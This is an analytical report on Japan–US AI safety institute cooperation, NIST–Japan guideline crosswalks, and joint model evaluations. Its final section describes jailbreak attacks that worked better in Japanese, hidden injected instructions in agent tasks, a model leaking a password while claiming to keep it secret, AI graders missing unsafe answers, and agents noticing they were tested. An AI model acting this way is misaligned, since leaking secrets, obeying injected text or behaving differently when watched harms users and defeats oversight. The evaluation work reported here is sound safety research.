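### The matching deal with South Korea

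The United States signed a similar memorandum with South Korea on 29 October 2025, a day after the Japanese deal, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It is also non-binding and unfunded. According to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*, it links CAISI with South Korea's AI Safety Institute through joint work on metrology and standards. The "refocusing" of J-AISI's partnership was thus part of a common American approach to allies and need not reflect disappointment with Japan.

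The general AI paragraphs of the two deals are also similar. Hoodline (2025), a local news site, quotes a White House passage that commits the United States and South Korea to pro-innovation policy frameworks, exports of trusted AI technology, enforcement of technology protection, industry standards and children's digital wellbeing. The Japanese text includes all of these. The Korean passage adds datasets ready for use in AI, while the Japanese passage adds a commitment to a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem. Tokyo also obtained a reference to an ecosystem led jointly by Japan and the United States. The two allies differed much more in what they did afterwards than in these texts.

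In February 2026 South Korea and the United States agreed to set up a working group to carry out their deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). Asia Business Daily reported that they agreed to this at a meeting with Kratsios, and that the group would discuss AI, research security, telecommunications, biotechnology, quantum technology, space and basic research. A working group does not guarantee results, but it makes someone responsible for arranging further meetings. Japan and the United States do not appear to have announced one for their own deal.

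### What has followed between J-AISI and CAISI

The two institutes are not publicly known to have met bilaterally, issued a joint document or tested a model as a pair since October 2025. NIST's list of recent news in mid-November 2026 includes a joint exercise by CAISI and the British institute, a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and an arrangement to help the US government evaluate AI that it buys, but nothing about Japan. Officials may well have met without announcing it, and the institutes also meet in the International Network. But the refocused partnership has no known public results that a company or foreign government could use.

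Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal a month before Japan did, so the form of agreement does not explain the difference between the British and Japanese cases. The British institute is much larger and had agreed to joint testing with the Americans in 2024, whereas J-AISI could not yet run its own evaluations and so had less to offer a partner. CAISI was short of leaders for much of 2026.

The Japan-U.S. Business Council and the U.S.-Japan Business Council met in Washington for two days in October 2026 and issued a joint statement on 7 October, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation*. They asked the two governments for interoperable AI governance tailored to risks and applications, and risk management based on the Hiroshima Process. They also urged cooperation between the "AI safety institutes" so that differing rules would not fragment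 the market and stifle industry-led innovation.

The councils wanted much the same thing from the institutes that the governments had promised a year earlier. They still used the old description for both bodies 16 months after the American one had changed its name, and they returned to the Hiroshima Process, which the deal had left out. A company that sells in both countries saves money if one set of tests satisfies both. This makes companies useful allies for J-AISI on measurement and common documentation, but they would be less reliable allies if the institutes wanted tests that delayed a product.

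On 20 October the digital and technology ministers of the G7, including those of Japan and the United States, discussed how to share information and respond quickly when attackers use advanced AI. They also agreed to consider common methods of assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. Tokyo and Washington had promised each other something close to such common methods in 2024. Despite Kratsios's dislike of global governance, the G7 is still working on the subject with both countries as members.

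### What the turn changed in Japan

J-AISI's programme shows few signs of the American turn. Its original tasks were already close to the new American ones, and included the surveys and standards for safety assessment described in The Japan News' *Govt to Launch AI Safety Institute in Jan* (2023). When the Americans proposed measurement and standards two years later, J-AISI could agree without giving up any of its work.

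Japan then moved in the opposite direction from the deal's wording. J-AISI signed its memorandum with Anthropic a day after the deal. Over the next few months came the ruling party's call for pre-release evaluations, the larger budget and the plan to triple the staff. The Cabinet Office also listed the lack of checks for hidden backdoors as one of J-AISI's weaknesses, and looking for backdoors is one of CAISI's six tasks. The two institutes may therefore be converging on security testing, although there is no sign that they planned this together.

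The Japanese government also kept the older vocabulary of safety, and its institute has not changed its name. In the draft of the second AI Basic Plan, published in June 2026, the government promised more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers on risks such as misuse, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*. The draft also included support for technology that detects AI-generated content, a subject that had disappeared from the bilateral text. In November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a meeting hosted by France that the most advanced AI brought new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*.

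Japan's agreement with India is the clearest evidence that the wording on AI in Japan's deal with the United States came largely from the American side. In July 2026, Takaichi and Prime Minister Narendra Modi issued a joint statement on AI, described in ANI's *India, Japan deepen AI cooperation across full tech stack*. They called for "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI, reaffirmed their support for the Hiroshima Process, and promised cooperation on model evaluation, capability assessment, benchmarks and safety tools. The AI section of the American deal, signed eight months earlier, also refers to a "secure and trustworthy" ecosystem, but it omits the word "safe", the Hiroshima Process and any promise to evaluate models. Growing concern about AI in the meantime may explain part of the difference. Even so, Japan seems to emphasize safety with partners who accept that language and innovation with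 the United States.

The American shift from safety to standards changed J-AISI's work with other institutes. Their joint publications now appear under a network name that does not include "safety", and the stated purpose of J-AISI's agreement with its most important partner is innovation.

### Was the cooperation emptied or only relabelled?

The cooperation had little to lose when the United States turned from safety to standards. Tests and meetings were missing after the turn, the commitments on AI-generated content and the Hiroshima Process were lost, and CAISI had no permanent director. But J-AISI and US AISI had never tested a model as a pair in 2024 either, when the US administration wanted cooperation on safety. Their main products were the crosswalks and a checked translation, and the clause on guidelines in the 2025 deal leaves room for more such work. J-AISI was also already weak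 during the Biden administration, and different wording from Washington would not have given it evaluators in 2025.

The documents fit better with the opposite view, that officials merely relabelled the work. CAISI's mandate still includes evaluating dangerous capabilities, voluntary agreements with developers continue, and measurement is part of testing. Since June 2026 the US government has also been asking for access to some models before release, which looks more like the safety policy of 2024 than Lutnick's 2025 announcement.

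But two changes were substantive. CAISI must now oppose foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome, so it can more easily help Japan measure a risk than regulate one. The most sensitive American testing has also moved into a classified process under the NSA. Even if J-AISI became better at evaluation, gained 70 more staff and built a good working relationship with CAISI, it might still not learn why the US government had put a particular model above the threshold.

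On balance, the two governments relabelled the partnership in October 2025 more than they changed it, and most of the damage to its prospects came from American decisions outside it. Those prospects could improve fairly easily. A working group like South Korea's, one published test by the two institutes, or a Japanese body among the trusted partners would each help more than another statement. The planned amendment to the AI Promotion Act could make cooperation harder. If it places duties on American developers, CAISI will have a reason under its mandate to argue against them, while J-AISI will be working for the government that imposed them.

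## How to map the NIST framework onto Japan's guidelines

A company can use NIST and J-AISI's two crosswalks without waiting for either government. Both compare version 1.0 of the NIST AI RMF with the first edition of the AI Guidelines for Business, by METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). *Crosswalk 1* (April 2024, six pages) compares terms, and *Crosswalk 2* (September 2024, fifteen pages) compares concepts.

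Both institutions put their names to the tables but did different parts of the work. The topics in Crosswalk 2 come from the playbook that NIST publishes alongside its framework, and the Japanese side picked the passages of its own guidelines that address each topic. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a public list of such tables, names J-AISI as the provider of both tables. NIST warns there that listing a table does not mean that NIST endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other.

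### Seven characteristics and ten principles

NIST describes a trustworthy AI system through seven characteristics, listed in the left-hand column of the table below. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2024) has ten common guiding principles for businesses that develop, provide or use AI. Each company should apply seven of them in its own work: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries expect companies to pursue the other three, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation, in cooperation with society.

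Crosswalk 1 lists NIST's definitions on the left and the closest Japanese wording on the right. Below each Japanese entry, it lists the principles that contain the same idea. Most of NIST's characteristics appear in two or more principles.

| NIST characteristic | Japanese principles that cover it | Main difference in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Safety, transparency | Accuracy, reliability and robustness count as safety; no definition of validation |
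| Safe | Safety, human-centric | Japanese safety is wider; disinformation comes under human-centric |
| Secure and resilient | Security | No clear mention of resilience |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability, transparency, safety, human-centric | Accountability means responsibility; transparency covers all disclosure |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency, accountability | Neither term has a definition |
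| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy protection, human-centric | Privacy has no definition |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness, human-centric | No categories of bias |

Security is the closest match. NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain its confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access, and the Japanese ministries use the same three terms. The ministries add that companies should take measures that are reasonable for current technology and accept that they cannot remove every vulnerability. Resilience, which NIST defines as withstanding unexpected events or failing safely, has no clear Japanese equivalent. A company can therefore easily reuse its security records, but its recovery plans go beyond the Japanese definition.

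### Four words that cover different things

Safety is the easiest term to misread because it covers more in Japan's guidelines than in the NIST AI RMF. Suppose the hospital's software for drafting discharge letters gets a drug dose wrong in one letter out of a thousand. Under the NIST AI RMF, the error rate is evidence about validity and reliability, and it becomes a safety matter when it endangers a patient's life or health. Japan's guidelines place the error rate itself under safety, because that principle includes accuracy and stable performance. The principle also includes human control, use within the intended purpose, and training data that are accurate and lawfully handled. A company that sent a Japanese customer only its records under NIST's "safe" heading would therefore leave out much of what the customer was looking for.

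The ministries want companies to avoid harming people's minds as well as their lives, bodies and property. Crosswalk 1 omits "minds" from its short definition of safety, although the list of principles below it includes "mind". NIST's definition mentions health, which may or may not cover harm to the mind.

NIST and the Japanese guidelines share the goal of fairness but differ in method. NIST divides bias into three kinds: systemic bias in data, institutions and society; computational and statistical bias, often from unrepresentative samples; and human-cognitive bias in how people read a system's output. The Japanese guidelines don't categorize bias this way, but list grounds on which companies should try to eliminate discrimination, including race, gender, national origin, age, political opinion and religion. Since some bias is unavoidable, the ministries also ask companies to decide whether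 the remaining bias is acceptable with regard to human rights and diverse cultures. Documentation that sorts biases into NIST's three kinds but doesn't record this decision is incomplete by Japanese standards.

Accountability can't really be compared, because Crosswalk 1 defines it only on the Japanese side. The ministries noted that some people use the word to mean explainability, but they define it as taking actual and legal responsibility for AI and setting up what is needed to do so. In practice, a company should name a responsible person, make data and decisions traceable, settle by contract who answers for what, and keep documents. Much of this overlaps with what NIST calls governing, so a company that follows the American framework will have some of the evidence under a different heading.

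NIST uses "transparency" more narrowly than the Japanese ministries do. The ministries explain in a footnote that NIST separates transparency (what happened in the system) from explainability (how it reached a decision) and interpretability (why, and what the decision means to the user). They themselves use "transparency" for everything to do with disclosing information, including keeping logs of training and decisions, telling people that AI is in use, and describing the system's abilities and limits. They do not expect companies to publish algorithms or source code, and they limit the whole principle to what is reasonable and technically possible. So telling users that they are dealing with an AI system would meet only a small part of the Japanese principle.

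### Japanese principles that NIST does not define

Crosswalk 1 ends with four terms from Japan's guidelines that the NIST AI RMF does not define: human-centric, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation.

The "human-centric" principle matters most, because the ministries treat it as the foundation for the rest. Companies must not violate human rights guaranteed by Japan's constitution or internationally, and should not build systems meant to manipulate people's decisions or emotions. The principle also covers excessive dependence on AI, disinformation, inclusion of vulnerable people, user support and the environment. Crosswalk 1 uses it as context for four of NIST's seven characteristics, so American companies will already have done some of this work. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists "human centricity" as a core concept of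 responsible AI in its executive summary, but does not include it among the seven characteristics.

NIST's framework and Japan's guidelines partly match on education. A category in NIST's govern function calls for staff who are "empowered, responsible, and trained" to manage AI risks, as worded in *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF (1.0)* from INCITS, an American standards committee. Japan's ministries go further and expect companies to educate customers and other stakeholders where necessary, and to discuss retraining as generative AI changes how people and software divide work.

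Fair competition and innovation have no such match in the NIST framework. The guidelines devote one sentence to fair competition and set out no specific measures for it. Under innovation, they mention research partnerships, interoperability, and sharing information as long as this does not hurt the company's own innovation. An auditor would have little basis for failing a company on either. The ministries included both because they wanted to promote AI as well as control its risks.

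### From NIST's subcategories to the Japanese text

Crosswalk 2 is the tool for this mapping. It lists 39 topics alphabetically, from accountability to validity. Each row gives the NIST subcategories linked to the topic, the sections of the Japanese guidelines that address it, and a remark on similarities and differences. In 33 rows the remark is "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means that NIST and J-AISI found no major conceptual difference, though smaller ones may exist.

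Each Japanese reference identifies an appendix, a role, a principle and an item. In "Appendix 4.A.P-5.ii", Appendix 4 covers AI providers, P stands for provider, 5 is the fifth principle (security), and ii is the second item under it, handling vulnerabilities. D stands for developer and U for business user, and their appendices are 3 and 5 respectively. A reference has to match the organization's role as well as the topic, because a business user's duty does not apply to a developer.

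In the row on decommissioning, or retiring a system, the American items are Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4, which emphasize mechanisms and responsibilities for shutting a system down safely. The Japanese items, U-7.i and U-7.ii, concern explaining matters to stakeholders, using the provider's documents and keeping to agreements. NIST and J-AISI conclude that the American framework stresses safe shutdown, while the Japanese one stresses informing people afterwards. Both Japanese items are for business users, so the row has no Japanese item for a software firm that withdraws a product or a laboratory that withdraws the underlying model.

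The row on adversarial attacks, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, links Govern 4.1, Manage 4.1 and Measure 2.7 to two Japanese security items for providers and users. According to the accompanying remark, both documents recognise the risk and NIST also recommends red teaming. This is misleading for developers of the most advanced systems. In Part 2.D of the guidelines, which applies to those systems, MIC and METI ask for internal and independent external testing, with red teaming as an example. The row does not cite that passage, so a developer relying on the table alone would conclude that only NIST recommends red teaming.

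Both the NIST framework and Japan's guidelines address pre-trained models, which a company takes from someone else and builds on, like the one behind the hospital's letter-writing tool. Manage 3.2, Map 4.1 and Map 4.2 in the NIST framework cover monitoring these models, which can introduce problems of privacy, bias, security and scientific validity, and documenting the company's own controls on third-party technology. The Japanese passages concentrate on security and treat it in more detail, including how to detect, prevent and remove poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. A company with good records on supplier risk under the NIST framework may therefore still lack a check for poisoned data.

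The row on secure and resilient systems almost certainly contains a mistake. The only section of the main Japanese text it cites is Part 2.C.8, which covers education and literacy. Security is covered in Part 2.C.5, which is cited only in the row on risky emergent behaviour, and the row on staff training does not cite Part 2.C.8. No row cites item VI of Part 2.D, which covers protecting advanced systems against physical, cyber and insider threats. Developers should look up item VI themselves, because the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a serious security worry.

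Three more rows record differences. On deployment, the Japanese ministries suggest incentives for people who report problems after release. On diversity, NIST adds that the people involved should come from different disciplines. On drift, the gradual change in a system's behaviour or accuracy after release, NIST adds regular monitoring.

The remark on the other 33 rows calls for caution. Crosswalk 2 has "No differences noted" for fairness, explainability, and security and resilience. But in Crosswalk 1 the same two institutions had found that the Japanese text had no categories of bias, no definitions of explainability or interpretability, and no clear mention of resilience. The tables do not quite contradict each other, since a document can deal with a subject without defining it, but anyone who reads only Crosswalk 2 will overestimate the agreement. Some rows are also very broad. The governance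 row matches all 19 subcategories of NIST's govern function to a handful of Japanese sections and appendices at once, so it is more useful as a reading list than as a guide to which provisions correspond.

The table's topics came from NIST, so it maps in only one direction, from NIST to Japan's guidelines. It leaves out Japanese expectations that have no matching American topic, including the main sections on fair competition and innovation. The table is more useful to a Japanese company that wants to show an American customer that it follows the NIST AI RMF, because the company can see every American topic and look for gaps on its own side.

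### A worked example

Suppose an American software firm uses another company's model to build a tool that drafts discharge letters. The firm already follows the NIST AI RMF, and a hospital in Osaka asks whether it also follows the Japanese guidelines. J-AISI issues no approvals, so nobody can certify that it does, and the firm has to make its own case. It could do this in seven steps.

1. *Settle the firm's role.* The Japanese items depend on it. If the firm connects to the model through the developer's interface, it is a provider. If it also fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own data, it is a developer too and needs both sets of items.
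2. *Turn Crosswalk 2 round.* The table goes by topic, while a firm that follows the NIST AI RMF probably keeps its records by subcategory. A subcategory can lead to many topics. Govern 1.2, which is about building the characteristics of trustworthy AI into company policy, appears in eight rows.
3. *Read the Japanese passages for that role.* The remark in the last column is no substitute. The firm can set the official Japanese wording of each American subcategory, from NIST's *AI リスクマネジメントフレームワーク（AI RMF 1.0）* (2023), beside the Japanese guideline, so that the hospital's staff can check the match themselves.
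4. *Sort the records.* Some will answer the Japanese item as they stand, some will need an addition, and some items will have no record at all.
5. *Fill the gaps,* including compliance with Japanese law. The ministries tell companies to observe the personal information act and copyright law, and an American privacy review does not establish that.
6. *Check the latest edition* of the guidelines, since the crosswalk refers to the first.
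7. *Write the explanation.* Under accountability, the ministries already describe what a company should tell stakeholders: how far it has implemented the principles, what stands in the way, and, for each main principle, the known risks and the measures against them. This is a ready-made outline for the firm's answer.

For a firm that is only a provider, part of the sorting might look like this.

| American record | Japanese item | Result |
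|---|---|---|
| Error rates in sample letters (Measure 2.5) | P-2.i, measures against risks to people | Carries over, filed under safety |
| Bias tests (Measure 2.11) | P-3.i, bias in the system's configuration and data | Add a decision on whether the remaining bias is acceptable |
| Privacy assessment (Measure 2.10) | P-4.i and P-4.ii, protecting privacy and preventing violations | Add a check against Japanese law |
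| Monitoring of the underlying model (Manage 3.2) | P-5.ii, handling vulnerabilities | Add a check for poisoning |
| Plan for retiring the tool (Govern 1.7) | None for providers | Keep, and add what the hospital needs to inform others |
| Staff training (Govern 2.2) | Education and literacy | Add training for the hospital's staff |
| No direct record | P-7.i, explaining to users how the firm follows the principles | Write new |
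| No direct record | Fair competition, innovation | Write a short statement |

Most of the technical evidence carries over, and most of the new work is in explanation, responsibility and Japanese law. The firm would also need to consider how the human-centric principle applies to its product. The ministries warn about people trusting automated systems too much, as a tired doctor would by signing letters without reading them.

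If the firm had trained the model itself and the model counted as an advanced AI system, Part 2.D would also apply. That part calls for testing before and after release, public reports on capabilities and limits, and sharing information about incidents. Crosswalk 2 covers it unevenly, so a frontier developer would do better to start from the Japanese text and work back to its American records.

### What the tables cannot settle

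Similar wording in the two frameworks does not show that practices are equivalent. The American firm could have run thorough bias tests under Measure 2.11 entirely in English, on American patients' records. The row on fairness would match these tests to the Japanese item on bias, with no differences noted. The hospital would still need to find out whether the tool treats an elderly patient in Osaka or a Brazilian resident of Japan as well as anyone else.

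Neither document sets pass/fail thresholds, and the Japanese ministries limit many of their requests to a "reasonable extent". So two firms could both map every item correctly even if one monitored its product daily and the other once a year. A customer can set numerical limits in the contract, such as a maximum error rate or a deadline for reporting faults. The harmonisation clause in the 2025 deal could in theory lead the governments to agree on such limits, but they have not done so.

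In a March presentation, J-AISI (2025) also told the government that companies and officials could use the American framework as a reference point for checking other countries' guidelines. Hiramoto's slides show the framework surrounded by documents that others have matched to it, including Singapore's testing framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A company could then go from the Japanese guidelines to NIST and on to Singapore without a table that compares the two directly. But each match tolerates some differences, and these add up. If a missing definition is overlooked in one table and a missing test in the next, the company may claim that two documents agree when nobody has compared them.

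Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the crosswalks work. J-AISI's January 2025 overview says its 2024 publications "enable global confirmation", but gives no figures on who has used the tables or for what. The two ministries surveyed businesses before updating the guidelines in 2026 and added accounts by IBM and Amazon Web Services of how the companies govern AI, according to their presentation on the update. These accounts describe the American companies' own practices and do not test the mapping. In October 2026, business leaders from both countries were still asking their governments for interoperable AI governance, so the crosswalks had evidently not met that need.

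Testing the crosswalks would take little effort. Two assessors could review the same company's records, one using the American framework and the crosswalks and the other using the Japanese guidelines directly. If they reached different conclusions on more than a few items, NIST and J-AISI would know which rows to rewrite.

### Later editions

The crosswalks still refer to the 2024 edition of the Japanese guidelines. Mondaq's *Publication of the AI Guidelines for Business Version 1.1* links to an interim text from November 2024, and versions 1.1 and 1.2 came after it. An August 2026 newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group treats the guidelines as part of the practical code of conduct that fills the gaps in Japan's AI law, so an outdated crosswalk causes more trouble than the guidelines' voluntary status suggests.

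A company can still use Crosswalk 1's comparison of terms as a guide, because MIC's English outline of version 1.2 of the guidelines has the same ten principles in the same order. The company should check the definitions against the new text.

Crosswalk 2 has aged worse, because many of its references are to individual items in the appendices. The ministries made several changes in 2026 that affect them:

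- They added AI agents, which they define as systems that sense their environment and act autonomously towards a goal, and physical AI, such as robots. Providers should limit an agent's permissions and build in points where a person decides.
- They clarified who does what. Fine-tuning belongs to developers. Connecting a model to a database that it consults when answering belongs to providers, and the ministries moved guidance on this from the developers' appendix to the providers' one.
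- They warned developers that the reasons a language model gives for its answer are plausible text and do not explain its internal decision process. This bears directly on explainability, where Crosswalk 2 has no difference noted.
- They moved discriminatory output from technical risks to ethical and legal ones, since technical properties alone do not decide whether an output is discriminatory.

If the letter-writing tool could also book follow-up appointments by itself, the new guidance on agents would apply and the crosswalk would not help. MIC has published an English version of the main text with the changes marked, which makes the comparison easier. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) expects the ministries' draft user guide and a planned chatbot to make the guidelines easier to use. But the official checklist and worksheet, which a company could use to document its compliance, are available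 only in Japanese.

On the American side, Crosswalk 2 omits NIST's Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to generative AI and came out in July 2024, two months before the table. Singapore matched its testing framework to the profile in May 2025, but NIST's list had no Japanese equivalent in June 2026. For a chatbot or writing tool, this is a larger gap than the Japanese updates, because an American company that makes one may well work from the profile. Others have kept their tables up to date, including INCITS, which revised its *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* in August 2025.

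NIST is also revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Department of Commerce to keep the core structure while making "targeted modifications", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They valued the framework as a common language that works in the United States and abroad. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress.

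If NIST keeps the four functions and their numbering, most of Crosswalk 2 will still apply. The deletions would affect subjects that Japan has kept. Disinformation, diversity and inclusion, and environmental sustainability are three of the six headings under the human-centric principle, and Hiramoto lists preventing misinformation among the points that J-AISI's evaluation guide covers. The row on diversity depends on a NIST category that begins "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion", wording that is hard to reconcile with the White House's instruction. An American company selling in Japan might then have to keep records for its Japanese customers on subjects that the NIST framework no longer mentioned.

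## How the institutes test models together

J-AISI and CAISI both belong to the International Network, but they have never both run tests in the same Network exercise. The Network has published results from three joint exercises. The American institute helped lead a pilot in late 2024, in which Japan did not run tests. Japan then helped lead an exercise on languages, to which the Americans contributed only analysis, and took part in another on AI agents without the Americans.

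| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | November 2024 | February 2025, full report in July | July 2025 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two as agents and two in the cyber tests, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Three public question sets | Over 6,000 translated prompts; 130,800 cyber runs | 156 tasks per model and language; 119 cyber tasks, ten attempts each |
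| Who ran the tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and Australia repeating one language each; Britain for cyber | Singapore; Britain, the EU and Australia for cyber |
| Japan | Not named as a tester | Co-leader, translator, tester and grader | Translator and grader |
| United States | Tester | Input and analysis on cyber | Not a participant, though the cyber testers used its code |

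### The pilot and its settings

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions with known answers: school mathematics problems, reading questions that sometimes had no answer in the text, and a general test in fourteen languages. The members knew that the first two were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to compare the testers, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

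On the mathematics problems, the three institutes' first results differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore lowest at 89.9%. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, so they exchanged code and transcripts to find the cause. The results differed because of the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and the limit on how much the model could write. After the teams aligned these, Singapore's result was 96.2%, the United States' 96.4% and Britain's 94.8%. Under a law with a pass mark of 90%, the model would have failed on Singapore's first result and passed on its second.

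The scores varied more on the reading questions, though this time no team had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, on a measure that combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. Basic instructions are closer to what an ordinary user would type, but the American approach is better for testing dangerous capabilities, since a determined attacker would also refine the wording.

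US AISI ran the test on its own in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. US AISI had written the worked examples in English for every language, which may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, which gave J-AISI a way to contribute.

### English safeguards in Japanese

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the next exercise, and Japan's National Institute of Informatics supplied one of the question sets. J-AISI translated that set and put the other two into Japanese. The full set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to make a model break its rules, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Graders judged an answer acceptable if it was relevant and would not help someone intending harm.

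*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, without revealing which model had which score. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The safeguards were weakest against attempts to break the rules, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

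J-AISI also ran the Japanese tests itself. Across 251 prompts, attacks on one model succeeded in 63.7% of cases in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. The testers put the system's own instructions and the attack into a single message, which makes it harder for a model to give the system's instructions priority, so attacks on a finished product may succeed less often. But the comparison between languages does not depend on this setup, and the first model's 37-point gap is too large to be chance. A developer that tested that model only in English would have badly underestimated the risk to its Japanese customers.

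The models did not always do best in English. On privacy, one did about 8% worse in English than in the best of the other languages, and the other did about 14% worse. On the Japanese question set, J-AISI found 91.7% of one model's answers acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer out of 48.

Translation also caused problems. Literal translation left English names in foreign text, and some questions had a different meaning in another country. One prompt about misusing copyrighted work concerned T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the Canadian grader had no reason to object. The models also did not always answer in the language of the question. J-AISI found that 62% of the outputs in one set of Japanese tests were in English, so it is hard to say whether those tests measured safeguards in Japanese.

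The nine participants that Vij and colleagues list do not include the United States. It instead contributed to the cyber tests, which Britain led, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The British team tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, running each ten times in English and ten times in Korean, and on 13,000 questions from a French benchmark, also run ten times. Japan translated the hacking exercises and compared results in Japanese and English, and US staff joined the analysis. This is the only known case of the two institutes working on the same test. The members published no cyber scores in their summary and warned readers not to treat the tests as a judgment of any model's safety.

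### Human graders and AI graders

The tests produced too many answers for people to read them all, so the institutes had another AI model grade the answers and then had people check the grades. People and the AI grader disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese, at 18.9%.

The AI grader's most common mistake was accepting an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In a French test, a model told to keep a password secret replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012", the actual password. The AI grader recorded that the secret was safe.

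J-AISI published the fullest figures on AI grading. Its staff checked 400 answers from each of two models. They found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model, of which the AI grader had caught 41, and 30 from the second, of which it had caught 11. J-AISI thought that the AI grader showed promise as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted. But a screening tool should catch nearly everything and leave people to clear the false alarms, and this one missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers. The true gap between the AI and human graders may be larger, because the humans could see the AI's verdict before they gave their own.

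### The exercise on agents

In the third exercise, the institutes tested two models as agents with simulated tools, such as e-mail and file access, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, about 2,800 runs in all. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with fraud. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions from an attacker. In a third group, the request was harmless but easy to handle badly. For example, one user asked the agent to post some messages from a file. One of them contained a password, and a careful agent would leave that message out.

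The models did much worse than in conversation. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger model passed 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. A low score does not necessarily mean that an agent was unsafe, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, and they might have behaved differently with real money.

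J-AISI's staff graded the Japanese runs and checked some of Singapore's English grades. When the user was openly malicious, both models did slightly worse in Japanese than in English (44% against 49% for the better model, and 27% against 33% for the other). When the attack was hidden in a file, the better model did worse in Japanese (58% against 66%) and the other did better (13% against 8%). Both models did better in Japanese on the easily mishandled requests, but the better model's 72% against 68% is a difference of one task in 25. The large gap between Japanese and English in the earlier exercise did not reappear, although the models, tasks and form of attack had all changed.

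The AI graders did worse at judging agents than conversations. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. J-AISI's comparison shows that no simple correction would work, because the errors go in both directions. The AI grader was too lenient with the better model when the user was malicious, by 14 points in Japanese, but too strict when the attack was hidden in a file, by 29 points in Japanese and 40 in English.

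Translating the tools was harder than translating the prompts because the tools were code. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could not find the customer and the agent failed. The members decided to follow the coding habits of each language, but they could not check every translated function.

In the cyber part, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking exercises and varied the settings one at a time. Most settings had little effect. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text that a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) barely raised the scores. One of the two models did worse when its choice of words was made more random. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting, since both models scored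 much lower on Cybench than on the other set. On about half of the tasks in the easier set, the same model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Ten attempts were hardly more informative than five, but the result of a single attempt on those tasks would have been largely down to chance. The main results in the language exercise, and in the fraud and data-leak tasks of this exercise, all come from single runs.

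Japan's part in the exercise is easy to overstate. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a leader alongside Britain and Singapore, but Seah and colleagues credit Singapore with the tests of fraud and data leaks and Britain with the cyber tests. Japan is not among the members that ran or analysed the cyber tests. A notice from Japan's institute, J-AISI, refers to ten countries, which would be the Network's whole membership, but the report lists nine participants, not including the United States. However, the cyber testers used a version of Cybench written by CAISI, so some American work went into the results.

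### Testing since July 2025

As of October 2026, J-AISI's public list of international activities includes no later joint test. The Network turned to writing down testing methods. CAISI hosted members and companies in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluation. NIST (2026) noted that the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft on good practice in benchmark tests, and that CAISI would go on using the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests". According to UK AISI (2026), the members met in Seoul in July 2026 and issued their first guidance on best practice. This guidance gives Japan and the United States a common text on how to test.

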